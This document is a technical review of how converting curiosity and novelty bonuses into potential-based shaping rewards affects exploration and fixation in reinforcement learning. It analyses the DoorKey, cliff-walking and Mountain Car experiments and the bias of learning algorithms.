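A small test of the second theorem gave the agent 100 levers, only one of which paid a reward of 10. The potential was the number of different levers tried. A standard value-learning algorithm, DQN, tried more levers on average with this BAMPF than without it, and still converged to pulling the rewarding lever at every step. With a bonus of ten times the entropy of its last ten pulls, the agent kept alternating between the rewarding lever and others. If those ten pulls are all different, the bonus is about 23 per step (using natural logarithms), which exceeds the task reward of 10.

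Mountain Car is a more realistic test. A car in a valley has too little power to drive straight up to a flag, so it must first climb the opposite slope to gain momentum. Each step gives a reward of −1, and an episode ends when the car reaches the flag or after 200 steps. Lidayan and colleagues trained PPO agents ten times under each of four conditions.

| Added reward | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Slower to reach the flag than with the BAMPF |
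| Distance from the valley's lowest point, as a plain bonus | Went further from the bottom early on, then learned to avoid the flag |
| The same distance as an ordinary potential | Did not avoid the flag, but learned no faster |
| Greatest distance so far, as a BAMPF | Explored further sooner and reached the flag sooner |

The plain bonus was four times the car's distance from the bottom, so it outweighed the −1 reward for each step wherever that distance exceeded 0.25. Reaching the flag then made the agent lose all the bonuses it could have earned in the rest of the episode. With the ordinary potential, the shaping rewards cancel, but they are negative each time the car rolls back down to build momentum, which it has to do. The greatest distance so far does not fall when the car rolls back. The experimenters smoothed this maximum by adding only half of any new rise at each step, because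 the car sometimes reached a new maximum by luck before it could repeat it.

These results support the theory, but the potential relied on the designers' knowledge that distance from the bottom matters. The experiment also did not include PBIM, GRM or a general novelty bonus such as RND.

To address the noisy television problem, Lidayan and colleagues split curiosity into two potentials. One is the error of a fixed model on the current state, which works like an ordinary potential. The other is the best accuracy the agent's forward model has reached so far on a fixed set of test transitions. Watching the screen can't raise that accuracy indefinitely. The designer can occasionally replace the fixed model and the test transitions between episodes, but must keep each set of transitions long enough for the accuracy to level off.

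They tried this on a row of eight states with a television near the start and the reward at the far end. An agent with a strong, unconverted curiosity bonus reliably ended up watching the screen. With the converted bonus, it found the reward sooner than an agent with no bonus and kept collecting it. However, they set the fixed model's errors by hand, at 0 for the first state, 1 for the next three and 3 for the last four. The resulting potential rises towards the reward, so the test is better evidence that the conversion is safe than that a learned measure of novelty would guide the agent well.

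### What clipping does to a loop

Novelty can also serve as a potential without any record of the whole history, as in GRM with D = 1. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *BeBold*, published the first version of NovelD, the bonus that counts rises in novelty but not falls. A year later Zhang, Xu and colleagues, in *NovelD*, defined it as

max[novelty(s′) − α · novelty(s), 0], given only on the first visit to s′ in an episode.

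Suppose state A has a novelty of 0.2 and state B a novelty of 1, and an agent that starts in A moves back and forth between them. For simplicity, let the novelties stay constant and ignore the discount.

| Rule for the bonus | A to B | B to A | Total after ten loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in novelty | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Difference clipped at zero | 0.8 | 0 | 8 |
| Clipped, first visits only | 0.8 once, then 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
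| Unclipped, with α = 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.3 | 6 |

With clipping, the agent gains 0.8 on every loop because the penalty for the trip back no longer cancels the reward for the trip out. A scaling factor α below 1 also breaks the cancellation, even without clipping. Zhang and colleagues noted that the clipped difference alone can make an agent go back and forth, so they added the first-visit rule.

*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) measured a similar failure with distance to a goal instead of novelty. The bonus telescoped when distance was used as a potential. When the same signal was used in a form that did not telescope and rewarded some loops, agents went in circles in almost every episode, and none of 20 runs learned the task.

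The first-visit rule stops the loop, but the agent can still gain from a detour. If it passes through B on its way to a goal, it keeps 0.8, while delaying a reward of 1 by two steps reduces its value by only about 0.02 at γ = 0.99. The agent can repeat the detour in every episode, though the incentive fades as B becomes less novel. With inverse visit counts and ten earlier visits to A, even endless looping without the first-visit rule would earn at most 2.83 in total. RND has no such fixed limit, because its novelty fades only as fast as its predictor learns.

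NovelD explores well in practice. It solved all the fixed MiniGrid tasks in Zhang and colleagues' tests within 120 million steps, while the other methods scored zero on half of them. Clipping at exactly zero and α = 0.5 worked best among the settings they tried, so the choices that break the cancellation also helped performance. However, in a test on four corridors of different lengths, a NovelD agent without clipping still divided its visits almost evenly among them, while an RND agent spent nearly all its time in two.

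NovelD was still a standard point of comparison in 2026. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, tested it in a grid world with an invisible path. When the only reward was for success, NovelD raised the success rate of agents with a RetNet memory network from 16% to 53%. When the task also rewarded progress along the path, NovelD made little difference to the RetNet agents and lowered the success rate of agents with a GRU memory network from 31% to 26%. The experiment can't show whether this drop occurred because NovelD changed the optimal policy or because it slowed learning.

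### A recent bonus without clipping

*Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses an unclipped difference, γΦ(next) − Φ(now). The potential Φ measures how far the current state is from the average of a batch of training data. This distance combines the difference in predicted reward with the difference in predicted next state, so that irrelevant details such as lighting should count for little.

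They claim policy invariance, but their proof treats Φ as a function of the state alone, while their formula also uses the agent's action. Summing the shaping rewards then leaves −Φ(s, a), which can differ between actions, as it did in the 2015 method of Harutyunyan and colleagues. The changing batch average is a smaller problem, as long as the program uses the same average for both potentials in a transition.

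The bonus did drive exploration. In mazes without any task reward, agents using it visited 87% of one map within 100,000 steps, compared with 71% for the best competing method and 42% for RND. On the hardest layout, which had a bottleneck, they visited 47%, compared with 46% for the best competitor. If the bonus cancelled exactly, every policy would be equally good without a task reward, so a fully trained agent would have no reason to prefer exploring. The wide coverage must therefore come from how the agents learned before they converged, or from parts of the bonus that did not cancel.

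## Why would a bonus that cancels out still help an agent explore?

A converted bonus adds nothing to any policy's return, so it can help exploration only by changing how the agent learns while its estimates are still wrong. The size of this effect depends on the learning algorithm, and for one simple kind it is zero on average.

### Learning from whole episodes

Policy-gradient methods adjust the parameters of a policy directly. After an episode, the simplest of them, REINFORCE, goes through the steps and changes the parameters in the direction

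∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) · Gₜ.

Here π(a|s) is the policy's probability of taking action a in state s, and Gₜ is the discounted reward from step t to the end of the episode. The gradient ∇log π points in the direction that makes the chosen action more likely, so a positive return raises that action's probability and a negative return lowers it.

With a converted bonus, Gₜ becomes Gₜ − Dₜ, where the debt Dₜ contains only bonuses from before step t. Because Dₜ is already fixed when the agent chooses its action, its average effect on the update is

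−Dₜ Σ π(a|s) ∇log π(a|s) = −Dₜ ∇ Σ π(a|s) = −Dₜ ∇1 = 0,

with the sums over all actions a. The last step holds because the probabilities always add up to 1.

*High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz et al., 2015) proves that subtracting any quantity that depends only on earlier states and actions leaves the expected gradient unchanged. The debt meets this condition if the bonus is future-agnostic. *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak et al., 2023) states the same result for ordinary state-dependent potentials, and *Beyond Imitation* (2025) gives a short proof for the undiscounted case.

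This is stronger than policy invariance because it holds throughout training, not just for the best policies. The bonus gives an agent that learns this way no systematic push towards novelty, no matter how large it is or how late it cancels out.

The bonus still adds noise to the agent's updates. Suppose a policy with one parameter chooses action A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, the debt is 1, and the agent has never found a task reward. In the usual logistic form, ∇log π is 0.1 for A and −0.9 for B, so the debt moves the parameter by −0.1 when the agent chooses A and by +0.9 when it chooses B. These updates average to zero (0.9 · −0.1 + 0.1 · 0.9 = 0), but each one still changes the policy. Without the bonus, the parameter would not move at all.

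Gupta and colleagues show that shaping can raise the variance of the updates in this way. It can also lower the variance if the debt is close to the agent's expected return. In the 36-step DoorKey example, the debt under PBIM is about 0.96 just before the agent collects a goal reward of 1, so little is left to vary.

Longer delays usually mean more noise, because the debt is larger. With a steady bonus F and γ = 0.99, the debt after 100 steps is about 1F if D = 1, 10.6F if D = 10, and 173F under PBIM. Subtracting the mean bonus keeps the debt closer to zero. A critic that receives the debt as an input can remove the noise entirely, because it learns to predict −Dₜ and the update uses only the difference between the return and the prediction.

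### How wrong estimates let the bonus through

PPO and similar algorithms usually don't rely on whole-episode returns alone. They use generalised advantage estimation, the method that Schulman and colleagues introduced. It starts from the temporal-difference error

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ),

where rₜ is the total reward at step t and V is the critic's estimate. This error measures how much better a step went than the critic expected. The advantage estimate, which takes the place of Gₜ in the update, is

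Aₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

At λ = 1, the critic's later estimates cancel and leave the actual return minus V(sₜ), so the converted bonus again has no average effect. Below 1, later temporal-difference errors get less weight, and the critic's estimates replace part of the actual return. Schulman and colleagues show that this biases the update only where the critic is wrong.

At first, the critic is wrong about the repayments. Suppose the agent receives a bonus f at step t and repays f/γ^k at step t + k. Let c be the share of this debt that the critic has learned to include in its estimates for the steps in between. The bonus then enters two of the errors: it adds (1 − c)f to δₜ and subtracts (1 − c)f/γ^k from the error at step t + k. In the weighted sum, the powers of γ cancel, and the bonus contributes

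f(1 − c)(1 − λ^k)

to Aₜ. For an untrained critic (c = 0), this is the uncancelled part given earlier, 40% of the bonus for a ten-step delay at λ = 0.95. Once the critic has learned half of the debt, it falls to 20%, and at c = 1 nothing is left. The agent is therefore drawn to novelty early in training, and the attraction fades as the critic improves.

The formula follows from the definition of the estimator, not from measurements. It implies that the benefit of a converted bonus should disappear at λ = 1, apart from any effect of noise. Forbes and colleagues did not test this prediction in their DoorKey experiments, which varied α, γ and the delay but not λ.

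A bias helps exploration here, but Schulman and colleagues warn that bias can make an algorithm settle on a poor solution even with unlimited data. Designers accept some bias because a lower λ reduces variance. In a test of balancing a pole on a cart, λ between 0.92 and 0.99 gave the best results. At these settings, a repayment has little effect on the update if it comes much more than 12 to 100 steps after the bonus.

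How long the bonus attracts the agent also depends on the critic's inputs. If they include the debt, the critic only has to learn that each unit of debt lowers the value by one unit. It can then apply this rule in rooms the agent has never entered, so the bonus may stop attracting the agent before it has explored them. A critic that receives only the current observation has to learn about repayments place by place. This prolongs the attraction, but the error may then never go away, as in the example of the two corridors. Adding the debt to the critic's inputs therefore makes the guarantee more reliable but may reduce exploration, an effect that Forbes and colleagues did not measure. Their DoorKey network had a memory layer, so its critic could in principle work out part of the debt.

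The delay is easiest to see in Q-learning, which updates a table of action values after every step. In a corridor with one action per state, a learning rate of 1 and a bonus that does not fade, the action that earns the bonus gets the value f on the first pass, and the action k steps later, where the bonus is repaid, gets −f/γ^k. Each further pass carries the repayment back by one step, so on pass k + 1 it reaches the action that earned the bonus. This takes longer with several actions per state, because Q-learning passes back the value of the best action, and an untried action with a value of zero looks better than one that led to a repayment. The agent then tries the untried actions, which is itself a form of exploration.

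### A race against the repayment

Laud's reward horizon describes the same effect in more general terms. According to Bahrpeyma, Laud and DeJong showed in 2003 that when this horizon is short, learning time grows polynomially with the size of a critical region rather than the whole environment. With a novelty bonus, the horizon for finding out that a place is new is one decision. The horizon for the subtraction that cancels the bonus is D decisions under a fixed delay and up to the whole episode under PBIM. Forbes and colleagues lengthen this second horizon on purpose.

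The agent therefore has to find the task reward and begin learning from it before the critic learns the repayments. Otherwise, the agent ignores the bonus while it still needs guidance, and a plain bonus would have worked better. Forbes and colleagues give this as the reason PBIM learned more slowly than the plain bonus in their easiest DoorKey setting. The explanation is plausible, but they recorded episode lengths and not the critic's estimates, so the experiment does not establish whether the agents had learned to ignore the bonus while they still needed guidance.

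### What a longer delay costs

When an episode ends, the agent receives all the remaining negative reward that cancels its earlier bonuses in one step. Continuing the episode does not actually reduce this penalty, but with λ below 1 and an untrained critic, each step of delay multiplies the penalty's weight in the update by λ. At λ = 0.95, delaying the end by 20 steps makes the penalty look 64% smaller. The error that draws the agent to novelty therefore also discourages it from finishing the task.

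In the worst case, reaching the goal brings a negative reward. Müller and Kudenko derive a condition for avoiding this in ordinary shaping: the goal reward minus the potential of the state before the goal must exceed (1 − γ)Q₀, where Q₀ is the agent's initial value estimate. For a converted bonus, the potential is the debt. If the initial estimates are zero and the goal is worth 1, the debt must be below 1 when the agent arrives. Otherwise, a Q-learning agent that reaches the goal for the first time lowers its estimate of the move that got it there.

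The table applies this to the 36-step DoorKey example, with γ = 0.995, λ = 0.95 and a new state on each of the first 35 steps. All of its figures are calculated.

| Delay | Share of the first bonus left in the update by an untrained critic | Debt at the goal with α = 0.025 | Largest α at which the goal step still pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| D = 1 | 5% | 0.025 | 0.99 |
| D = 10 | 40% | 0.26 | 0.097 |
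| PBIM | 83% | 0.96 | 0.026 |

A long delay lets more of each bonus through but requires a smaller bonus. At the largest safe α, the share that gets through is about 0.05 with D = 1, 0.04 with D = 10 and 0.02 under PBIM. A long delay therefore makes the push to explore last longer, though not stronger at the start, because the critic takes longer to link a distant subtraction to the bonus it cancels.

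These figures make PBIM look better than it should, because an untrained agent is likely to need far more than 36 steps to find the goal. Under PBIM, the bonuses still to be cancelled accumulate throughout, while a fixed delay limits them to the last D. An intermediate delay looks like a reasonable compromise, and D = 10 was the most consistent choice in the DoorKey experiments. The best delay must depend on λ, the length of the task and how fast the critic learns, but there is no formula yet for calculating it from them.

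### Why a fixed potential is only a first guess

Q-learning agents that receive ordinary shaping rewards offer a useful comparison, because there the effect on learning is known exactly. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003), compares two learners with the same experience. One starts with the values Q(s, a) and receives shaping rewards from a fixed potential Φ. The other starts with Q(s, a) + Φ(s) and receives none. After a step, the shaped learner corrects its estimate in proportion to the error

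r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a).

The unshaped learner's error contains the same terms, because Φ(s′) and Φ(s) are already part of its values. Both tables therefore change by the same amount at every step, so they always differ by Φ(s). This difference is the same for every action in a state, so both learners choose actions the same way under the common selection rules.

A fixed potential thus acts as a first guess, which experience gradually overwrites. Wiewiora cites earlier results showing how much this guess can matter when an agent has to reach a goal. If the initial values are too low, the time to the first success can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. If they are too high and the environment is deterministic, it grows only polynomially, because each disappointing attempt makes the untried actions look better. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded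 Offline Data* (2025) cites a related finding that, for agents that take a random action with a small fixed probability, learning speed depends on how optimistic the initial values are compared with the potential.

Devlin and Kudenko showed that this equivalence does not hold when the potential changes. To match the shaped learner, the unshaped learner would have to adjust all its values for a state each time that state's potential changed, but it initialises them only once.

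A converted bonus with D = 1 works like such repeated adjustments. Suppose a room's novelty falls from 1 to 0.2, ignoring the discount. To match it, the unshaped learner would have to lower all its values for the room by 0.8, and the next move into the room would pass this drop back to the previous state. If the visit counts reset at the start of an episode, the values would have to rise again, which no initial guess can reproduce. For longer delays, even repeated adjustments are not enough, because the debt depends on the agent's route and a table with one entry per state and action cannot store it.

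### Scale, offset and learned potentials

Recent experiments with ordinary shaping confirm that details that don't affect the best policy can determine whether an agent learns at all. In Q-learning, the first update raises an action's value only if the shaped reward exceeds (1 − γ)Q₀, where Q₀ is the initial Q-value. Müller and Kudenko therefore add a constant to the potential so that the shaped reward exceeds this threshold exactly when the agent moves towards higher potential.

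One experiment combined three initial values with different offsets on a grid where only the goal gave a reward. For each initial value, only the matching offset led to the optimal policy within 250,000 steps. When every step gave a reward of -1 instead, some runs with the matching offset learned very quickly. Others kept returning to a place where an earlier episode had run out of time, because the offset made every ending look rewarding.

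The offset also mattered for neural networks. On Mountain Car, where each step gives a reward of −1, agents learned to solve the task reliably only with offsets of 0 and 1 per step, and the predicted value of 1 worked best. When agents had to balance a pole, offsets of zero or below sped up learning, but with positive offsets the agents had almost no success.

These potentials were fixed and hand-made, so the numbers do not apply to novelty bonuses, but the condition does. By Müller and Kudenko's criterion, the shift of −F̄/γ that normalisation causes in the D = 1 conversion is right for an agent whose initial estimates are about F̄/γ, in a task with no reward before the goal. For an agent that starts at zero, the shift is slightly wrong, and this error is the same as the small reward for staying somewhere dull. They also warn that if a potential changes during training, the agent's values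 may be too high or too low for the new potential to guide it well. Every novelty bonus that fades has this problem, which they leave to future work.

*Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) uses the agent's current estimate of each state's value as the potential, so the shaping improves as the estimate improves during training. But if the estimates start at zero and the agent has not yet found any reward, the potential is zero everywhere and gives the agent no guidance. A novelty bonus is most useful during this period.

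Some theorems show that shaping speeds up learning, but they concern a different mechanism. *Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2022) studies an agent that plans with a learned model of its environment and has a rough estimate of each state's value. The agent uses this estimate to cap its own value estimates and to scale a count-based bonus, which shrinks roughly as 1/√n after n tries of an action. If the true optimal value never exceeds a known multiple of the rough estimate, the agent can soon rule out whole regions. If it starts in the middle of a maze, for example, it can skip the half without the goal. The proven bound on its losses then depends mainly on the number of states it cannot rule out. Although this bonus shrinks with experience, no later penalty cancels it. Forbes and colleagues prove no comparable bound on learning time for PBIM or GRM.

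## Does conversion stop fixation in small test environments?

Forbes and colleagues published the first evidence in 2024, from experiments on the DoorKey puzzle and on cliff walking, a grid world where the agent has to walk past a drop. They reported on four reward schemes in a student abstract and a conference paper, and added the GRM conversions in an extended paper that October. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) followed with a harder test on Montezuma's Revenge. The small tests give better evidence on whether conversion stops an agent from wasting time on the bonus than on whether it makes the agent learn faster.

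### The DoorKey experiment

The agent trained with PPO and used an LSTM, a recurrent layer that carries information from one step to the next. It needs this memory because it sees only part of the grid. Sixteen copies of the puzzle ran in parallel for 10 million steps in total, with a new layout in each episode. The bonus was α/n(s), with n(s) tallied per episode.

Forbes and colleagues chose three settings of α and γ in which they expected the bonus to change the optimal policy rarely, sometimes and often. The ratio α/(1 − γ), which limits how long an agent can benefit from stalling on a tile, is 0.5, 4 and 5 respectively. The last two settings have similar ratios, and the first differs from both in γ as well as α.

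The eight reward schemes were no bonus, the plain bonus, and two versions of each of three conversions (PBIM, GRM with D = 10, and GRM with D = 1), one with the mean bonus subtracted and one without. A scheme counted as converged if no episode in the last 1,000 records ran out of time. The final episode length is the mean over those records, and the time to convergence is the first step at which the agent's average episode length fell below that mean.

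Each cell gives the steps to convergence in millions, then the final number of steps per episode.

| Reward scheme | α = 0.005, γ = 0.99 | α = 0.02, γ = 0.995 | α = 0.025, γ = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 2.95; 35.9 | never; 634.8 | never; 634.8 |
| Plain bonus | 1.46; 37.3 | 2.88; 60.5 | 6.07; 62.0 |
| PBIM, normalised | 1.67; 36.4 | 1.67; 51.8 | 1.26; 51.2 |
| PBIM, unnormalised | 2.29; 37.1 | never; 635.9 | never; 634.7 |
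| GRM D = 10, normalised | 1.85; 36.8 | 1.50; 37.1 | 1.19; 38.0 |
| GRM D = 10, unnormalised | 1.01; 37.4 | 1.17; 37.6 | 1.18; 37.6 |
| GRM D = 1, normalised | 8.71; 36.9 | 2.62; 36.3 | 1.67; 37.5 |
| GRM D = 1, unnormalised | 5.39; 36.2 | never; 634.5 | 5.86; 35.7 |

### Less dawdling in DoorKey

With γ = 0.995, the agent with the plain bonus learned to reach the goal every time but took more than 60 steps, while most agents with a GRM bonus took 36 to 38. At this discount, reaching the goal in 62 steps gives a return of about 0.74, compared with about 0.83 for 38 steps, so the plain-bonus agent lost roughly a ninth of its return. This fixation was mild, since no agent gave up the goal for the bonus, whereas an agent in front of a noisy television may do so. The experiment therefore shows only that conversion can reduce delays in reaching the goal.

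GRM with D = 10 removed nearly all of the dawdling. Normalised PBIM removed less than half of it, ending at 51.2 steps in the third setting. In the conference paper, which had no GRM agents for comparison, Forbes and colleagues suggested that the policies were further from optimal because the higher γ made the puzzle harder to learn. Their later results count against this as the main reason, because seven of the eight GRM agents at γ = 0.995 finished in 38 steps or fewer.

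The long delay before repayment is a more likely cause, because more of the bonus reaches the agent while the critic is still learning to predict the debt. This fits the final lengths, which are longest for PBIM and shorter for both fixed delays. Forbes and colleagues also suspect that PBIM can "fool" an agent for longer than is useful. Whatever the cause, 10 million steps were not enough for PBIM's agent to reach the policy that is best according to the theorem.

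The unnormalised version of PBIM, which is the simplest form, did far worse. Its episodes averaged about 635 steps against a limit of 640, so it almost never reached the goal, and neither did the agent with no bonus. The large penalty at the end of each episode had apparently cancelled the bonus's benefit to exploration. In these two settings, the plain bonus was a better choice than this version of PBIM, even though agents trained with the plain bonus took longer than necessary to reach the goal.

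The comparison doesn't include the plain bonus with its mean subtracted but no repayment, so the table can't show how much of normalised PBIM's success comes from repaying the bonus and how much from centring it on zero. This is less of a concern for the D = 10 results, where conversion worked just as well without normalisation.

Bonuses that aren't based on counts can also lead agents to turn on the spot. *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026) studies a new way to compute curiosity bonuses and includes agents with the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) on MultiRoom, another MiniGrid task. It reports that in the smallest version, the ICM agent finished slightly below a PPO agent without a bonus. Turning changes the agent's view, and the ICM agents turned more, moved forward less, and got a larger share of their bonus from turning than agents with the new method did. With three or four rooms, however,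 the ICM bonus was clearly useful. These results support the claim that a bonus can hurt performance where the agent doesn't need help exploring, but the study didn't test whether potential-based conversion prevents this.

### When the plain bonus is nearly harmless

At α = 0.005 and γ = 0.99, agents gain nothing by stalling. All eight agents converged, and their final episode lengths were within 1.5 steps of each other. The agent with no bonus had the shortest episodes, at 35.9 steps, and the plain bonus added only 1.4 steps.

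The unnormalised D = 10 agent ended at 37.4 steps, slightly worse than the plain-bonus agent, although its bonus provably leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Differences of this size can therefore arise for reasons other than fixation, such as how far each agent had got in its training, so the 1.4-step difference is not good evidence of fixation.

The plain bonus halved the time the agent needed, from 2.95 million steps without a bonus to 1.46 million. Of the six conversions, only unnormalised D = 10 was faster than the plain bonus, at 1.01 million steps, and the other five were slower. Normalised PBIM was only a little slower, at 1.67 million, but the two D = 1 conversions took 5.39 and 8.71 million steps, considerably longer than with no bonus. The biases of the D = 1 conversion may explain these slow results.

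Forbes and colleagues describe PBIM's result here as a worst case that still offers a useful trade, since it learned faster than no bonus and ended with shorter episodes than the plain bonus. That is a fair description of PBIM, but the worst case in the table is D = 1, where the guarantee adds several million steps and brings almost no benefit. Designers usually don't know in advance which kind of setting a task is.

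### How much faster is conversion?

In the third setting, the plain bonus took 6.07 million steps to reach its target, normalised PBIM took 1.26 million and normalised D = 10 took 1.19 million. Each agent had a different target, so the roughly fivefold difference is not a direct comparison of speed. The plain-bonus agent had to get below 62.0 steps per episode and the D = 10 agent below 38.0.

The definition of convergence time can distort the comparison in both directions. The D = 10 agent had the harder target, which understates its lead. But an agent that learns the task early and then stays just above its final average gets a late convergence time, even if it improves very little after the first million steps. This may have happened with the plain bonus, whose convergence time doubled from 2.88 to 6.07 million steps between the second and third settings while its final length hardly changed.

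Forbes and colleagues acknowledge the problem in the first setting, where the normalised D = 10 agent learned to reach the goal consistently before the plain-bonus agent did, but its official time is later because it took longer to shorten its route. They had a good reason to keep the definition, because they had chosen it before running the experiments. But reporting when each agent first got below some common length, say 70 steps, would have made the speeds comparable.

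The claim that conversion can speed up learning doesn't depend on the exact ratio. In each γ = 0.995 setting, both D = 10 agents had reached about 38 steps by 1.5 million training steps, while the plain-bonus agent was still above its own, much longer average. Conversion sped up learning where the plain bonus was misleading the agent, but usually slowed it elsewhere.

### One agent per cell

The standard deviations in DoorKey are little help in predicting whether another training run would give the same result. They measure the spread over the 16 parallel processes, and much of that spread comes from the puzzle itself, since some layouts put the key and door further from the goal than others. In the student abstract, Forbes and Roberts call the processes "16 trials", which readers could mistake for 16 independently trained agents. In the two longer papers, they are processes that ran concurrently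 within a run.

The significance tests have the same limitation. Forbes and colleagues report a t-statistic of 36.5 for the difference between normalised PBIM and the plain bonus in the third setting. With a gap of 10.8 steps and standard deviations of 22.7 and 27.9, a value that large requires roughly 15,000 observations for each method. The test therefore shows that one trained agent was reliably slower than another. Showing that agents trained with the plain bonus would usually be slower requires treating each training run as a single observation.

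The table contains signs that runs vary. Unnormalised D = 1 failed completely at α = 0.02, but at α = 0.025 it ended with the shortest episodes of all, 35.7 steps. Forbes and colleagues point out that a larger α gives a stronger signal. A lucky early find of the goal would explain the difference equally well. The no-bonus agent is another example, since it succeeded at γ = 0.99 and failed at 0.995, and the discount factor can hardly matter until an agent has found some reward to discount. (Its two failures look like a single run listed twice. Without a bonus α has no effect, and the figures agree to the decimal place.)

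The abstract, the conference paper and the extended paper also share the same numbers for the four original schemes, so they count as one experiment. The D = 10 results come closest to a replication, and their consistency is more persuasive than any of the p-values. All six agents, across three settings and with or without normalisation, converged within 1.85 million steps and finished in 36.8 to 38.0 steps per episode.

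### A bonus that was not allowed to fade

Cliff walking takes place on a grid with four rows. The agent has to get from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right corner, and the bottom-row tiles between them are cliffs. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 100, stepping off the cliff gives −100 and any other move gives −1. In the short version, the best route goes up one tile, along the edge and down again. It takes 13 moves and has an undiscounted return of 88.

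The experiments used tabular Q-learning with γ = 0.99 and an RND bonus. Each result averages ten independent runs, which makes these experiments statistically sounder than the DoorKey ones. Forbes and colleagues set the predictor's learning rate to one millionth and multiplied its error by 1,000. At a higher rate, the predictor might have learned this small grid and the bonus would have vanished, leaving no fixation to prevent.

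Forbes and colleagues say in both papers that they looked for environments where the plain bonus demonstrably does harm, and the conference paper describes the bonus as intentionally bad for the environment. This is a reasonable way to test a safety measure, but a designer can't learn from the results how often RND causes trouble, or whether conversion is worth having when the bonus fades normally. The researchers also call the outcome a textbook example of the noisy-television problem, but nothing in this grid is random, and the bonus persists because the predictor hardly learns.

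The two papers report different outcomes.

| | Conference paper | Extended paper |
|---|---|---|
| **Short grid** | | |
| Training episodes | 4,000 | 5,000 |
| Episodes until only 10% of actions are random | 2,250 | 180 |
| Plain RND | Did not reach the goal | Caught up at about 4,000 episodes |
| Unnormalised PBIM | Did not reach the goal | Distracted, but faster than plain RND |
| Normalised PBIM | Same return as no bonus | Learned at a similar rate to the other normalised conversions |
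| **4×50 grid** | | |
| Training episodes | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| No bonus | Had not found the goal | Among the best, with a final return of about 48 |
| Plain RND | Did not get past the 42nd column | At most about one step longer than the best |
| Normalised PBIM | Found the goal, but no stable policy | Among the best, with a final return of about 48 |

In the short grid, RND agents that at first seemed stuck did eventually reach the goal. The conference experiment may have stopped too soon, since it ended at 4,000 episodes, about when the RND agent caught up in the later experiment. But the later agents also cut their random actions much earlier, and without a run that changes only the number of episodes or only the timing of that cut, it isn't clear which mattered. Plain RND was the slowest scheme in either case. The agent with no bonus found the best route in around 500 episodes.

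The bonus delayed learning by thousands of episodes, and conversion removed most of that delay if the program also normalised. When Forbes and colleagues tested the final policies without random actions, only those trained with no bonus or with either version of D = 1 took the 13-move route in every run. The other conversions sometimes produced longer routes, and unnormalised D = 10 did worst.

### Why the delay mattered on the cliff

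D = 10 was the most reliable choice in DoorKey, but its unnormalised form was the weakest on the short cliff. Forbes and colleagues observe that normalisation became more important on the cliff as the delay grew. They don't give a reason, but the form of the learner may explain it.

Tabular Q-learning stores one value for each tile and action, so its estimates can't depend on the agent's debt. With D = 1 this matters little, because the RND bonus depends on the tile the agent has just entered, and so does the repayment due on the next step. Apart from the slow drift in the predictor, the debt is a function of the current tile, so the table can represent it.

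With a longer delay, the debt depends on the route, so the table can't represent it. The agent may then keep preferring the larger bonus, as in the two-corridor example. The DoorKey agent, by contrast, had a memory layer to help it track the debt.

A bonus that barely fades is also largely a constant reward for every step, so it encourages the agent to prolong the episode. Subtracting the mean removes that constant part and leaves much smaller debts. This would explain why normalised PBIM and normalised D = 10 did well despite their delays. The explanation is untested, but it would be easy to check by adding the debt to the Q-learning agent's state.

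### Fifty columns of cliff

Forbes and colleagues built the 4×50 grid to see whether conversion helps when the goal is hard to find. The conference paper compared an agent with no bonus, one with plain RND and one with normalised PBIM. After about 3,000 episodes, both agents with a bonus had higher average returns than the agent without one, but the difference was statistically significant only for normalised PBIM (p < 0.05). None of the three had a stable policy by the end, and their average returns stayed below −100.

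Returns in that range are hard to interpret. An agent that steps straight off the cliff gets −100, one that walks 40 tiles towards the goal and then falls gets about −140, and one that wanders until the 100-step limit gets −100. Among agents that don't reach the goal, a higher return can therefore mean less progress. The better evidence for PBIM is that only its agents had found the goal reward, though they had not yet passed that information back along the route.

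The advantage did not survive in the extended paper. There, an agent with no bonus reached a final return of about 48, as did normalised PBIM, normalised D = 10 and both versions of D = 1. Even plain RND needed at most about one extra step on average. Forbes and colleagues had expected the bonuses to do much better than ordinary Q-learning on this grid, and they did not. (They give the best possible result as 49 in 52 steps. Going up once, right 49 times and down once takes 51 moves and returns 50, so the real optimum is probably one better.)

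Longer training doesn't explain the change, since both papers state 10,000 episodes, with the same step limit, discount, exploration schedule and RND settings. Something else must have differed, perhaps in the code. Until someone identifies it, the earlier advantage over no bonus is weak evidence that conversion speeds up exploration.

There is also reason to expect ordinary Q-learning to work without an exploration bonus. If the Q-table starts at zero, as is common, untried actions look better than tried ones because each move gives a reward of -1. This steadily pushes the agent into new parts of the grid, which has only about 150 safe tiles. Although the long cliff is far from the start, the task does not really have sparse rewards for such an agent.

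The training curves on this grid also need careful reading, because one action in ten is still random late in training. If random actions are equally likely in all four directions, an agent walking along the edge has a 2.5% chance of falling at each of 48 tiles, so about 70% of its episodes end in a fall even if its policy is perfect. An agent that walks one row higher scores better in training but worse in the final test. Forbes and colleagues explain this effect and test the final policies without random actions, so the extended paper's final returns are a better guide than either set of curves.

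The long grid doesn't show lasting fixation, since all eight schemes ended within about a step of each other. It also doesn't repeat the advantage of normalisation. When Forbes and colleagues took the most common action on each tile across the ten runs, only PBIM and unnormalised D = 10 traced the best route, and unnormalised D = 10 had been the weakest conversion on the short grid.

### Speed with other kinds of reward

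Work on hand-made rewards gives further reason to consider speed and safety separately. In *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025) trained PPO on 29 simulated robot tasks, with five random seeds for each method. Each task had a heuristic reward, h, that engineers had designed to guide learning, such as a reward for moving a hand closer to an object. One method used h as a potential and gave the agent γh(next) − h(now), which is close to a D = 1 conversion.

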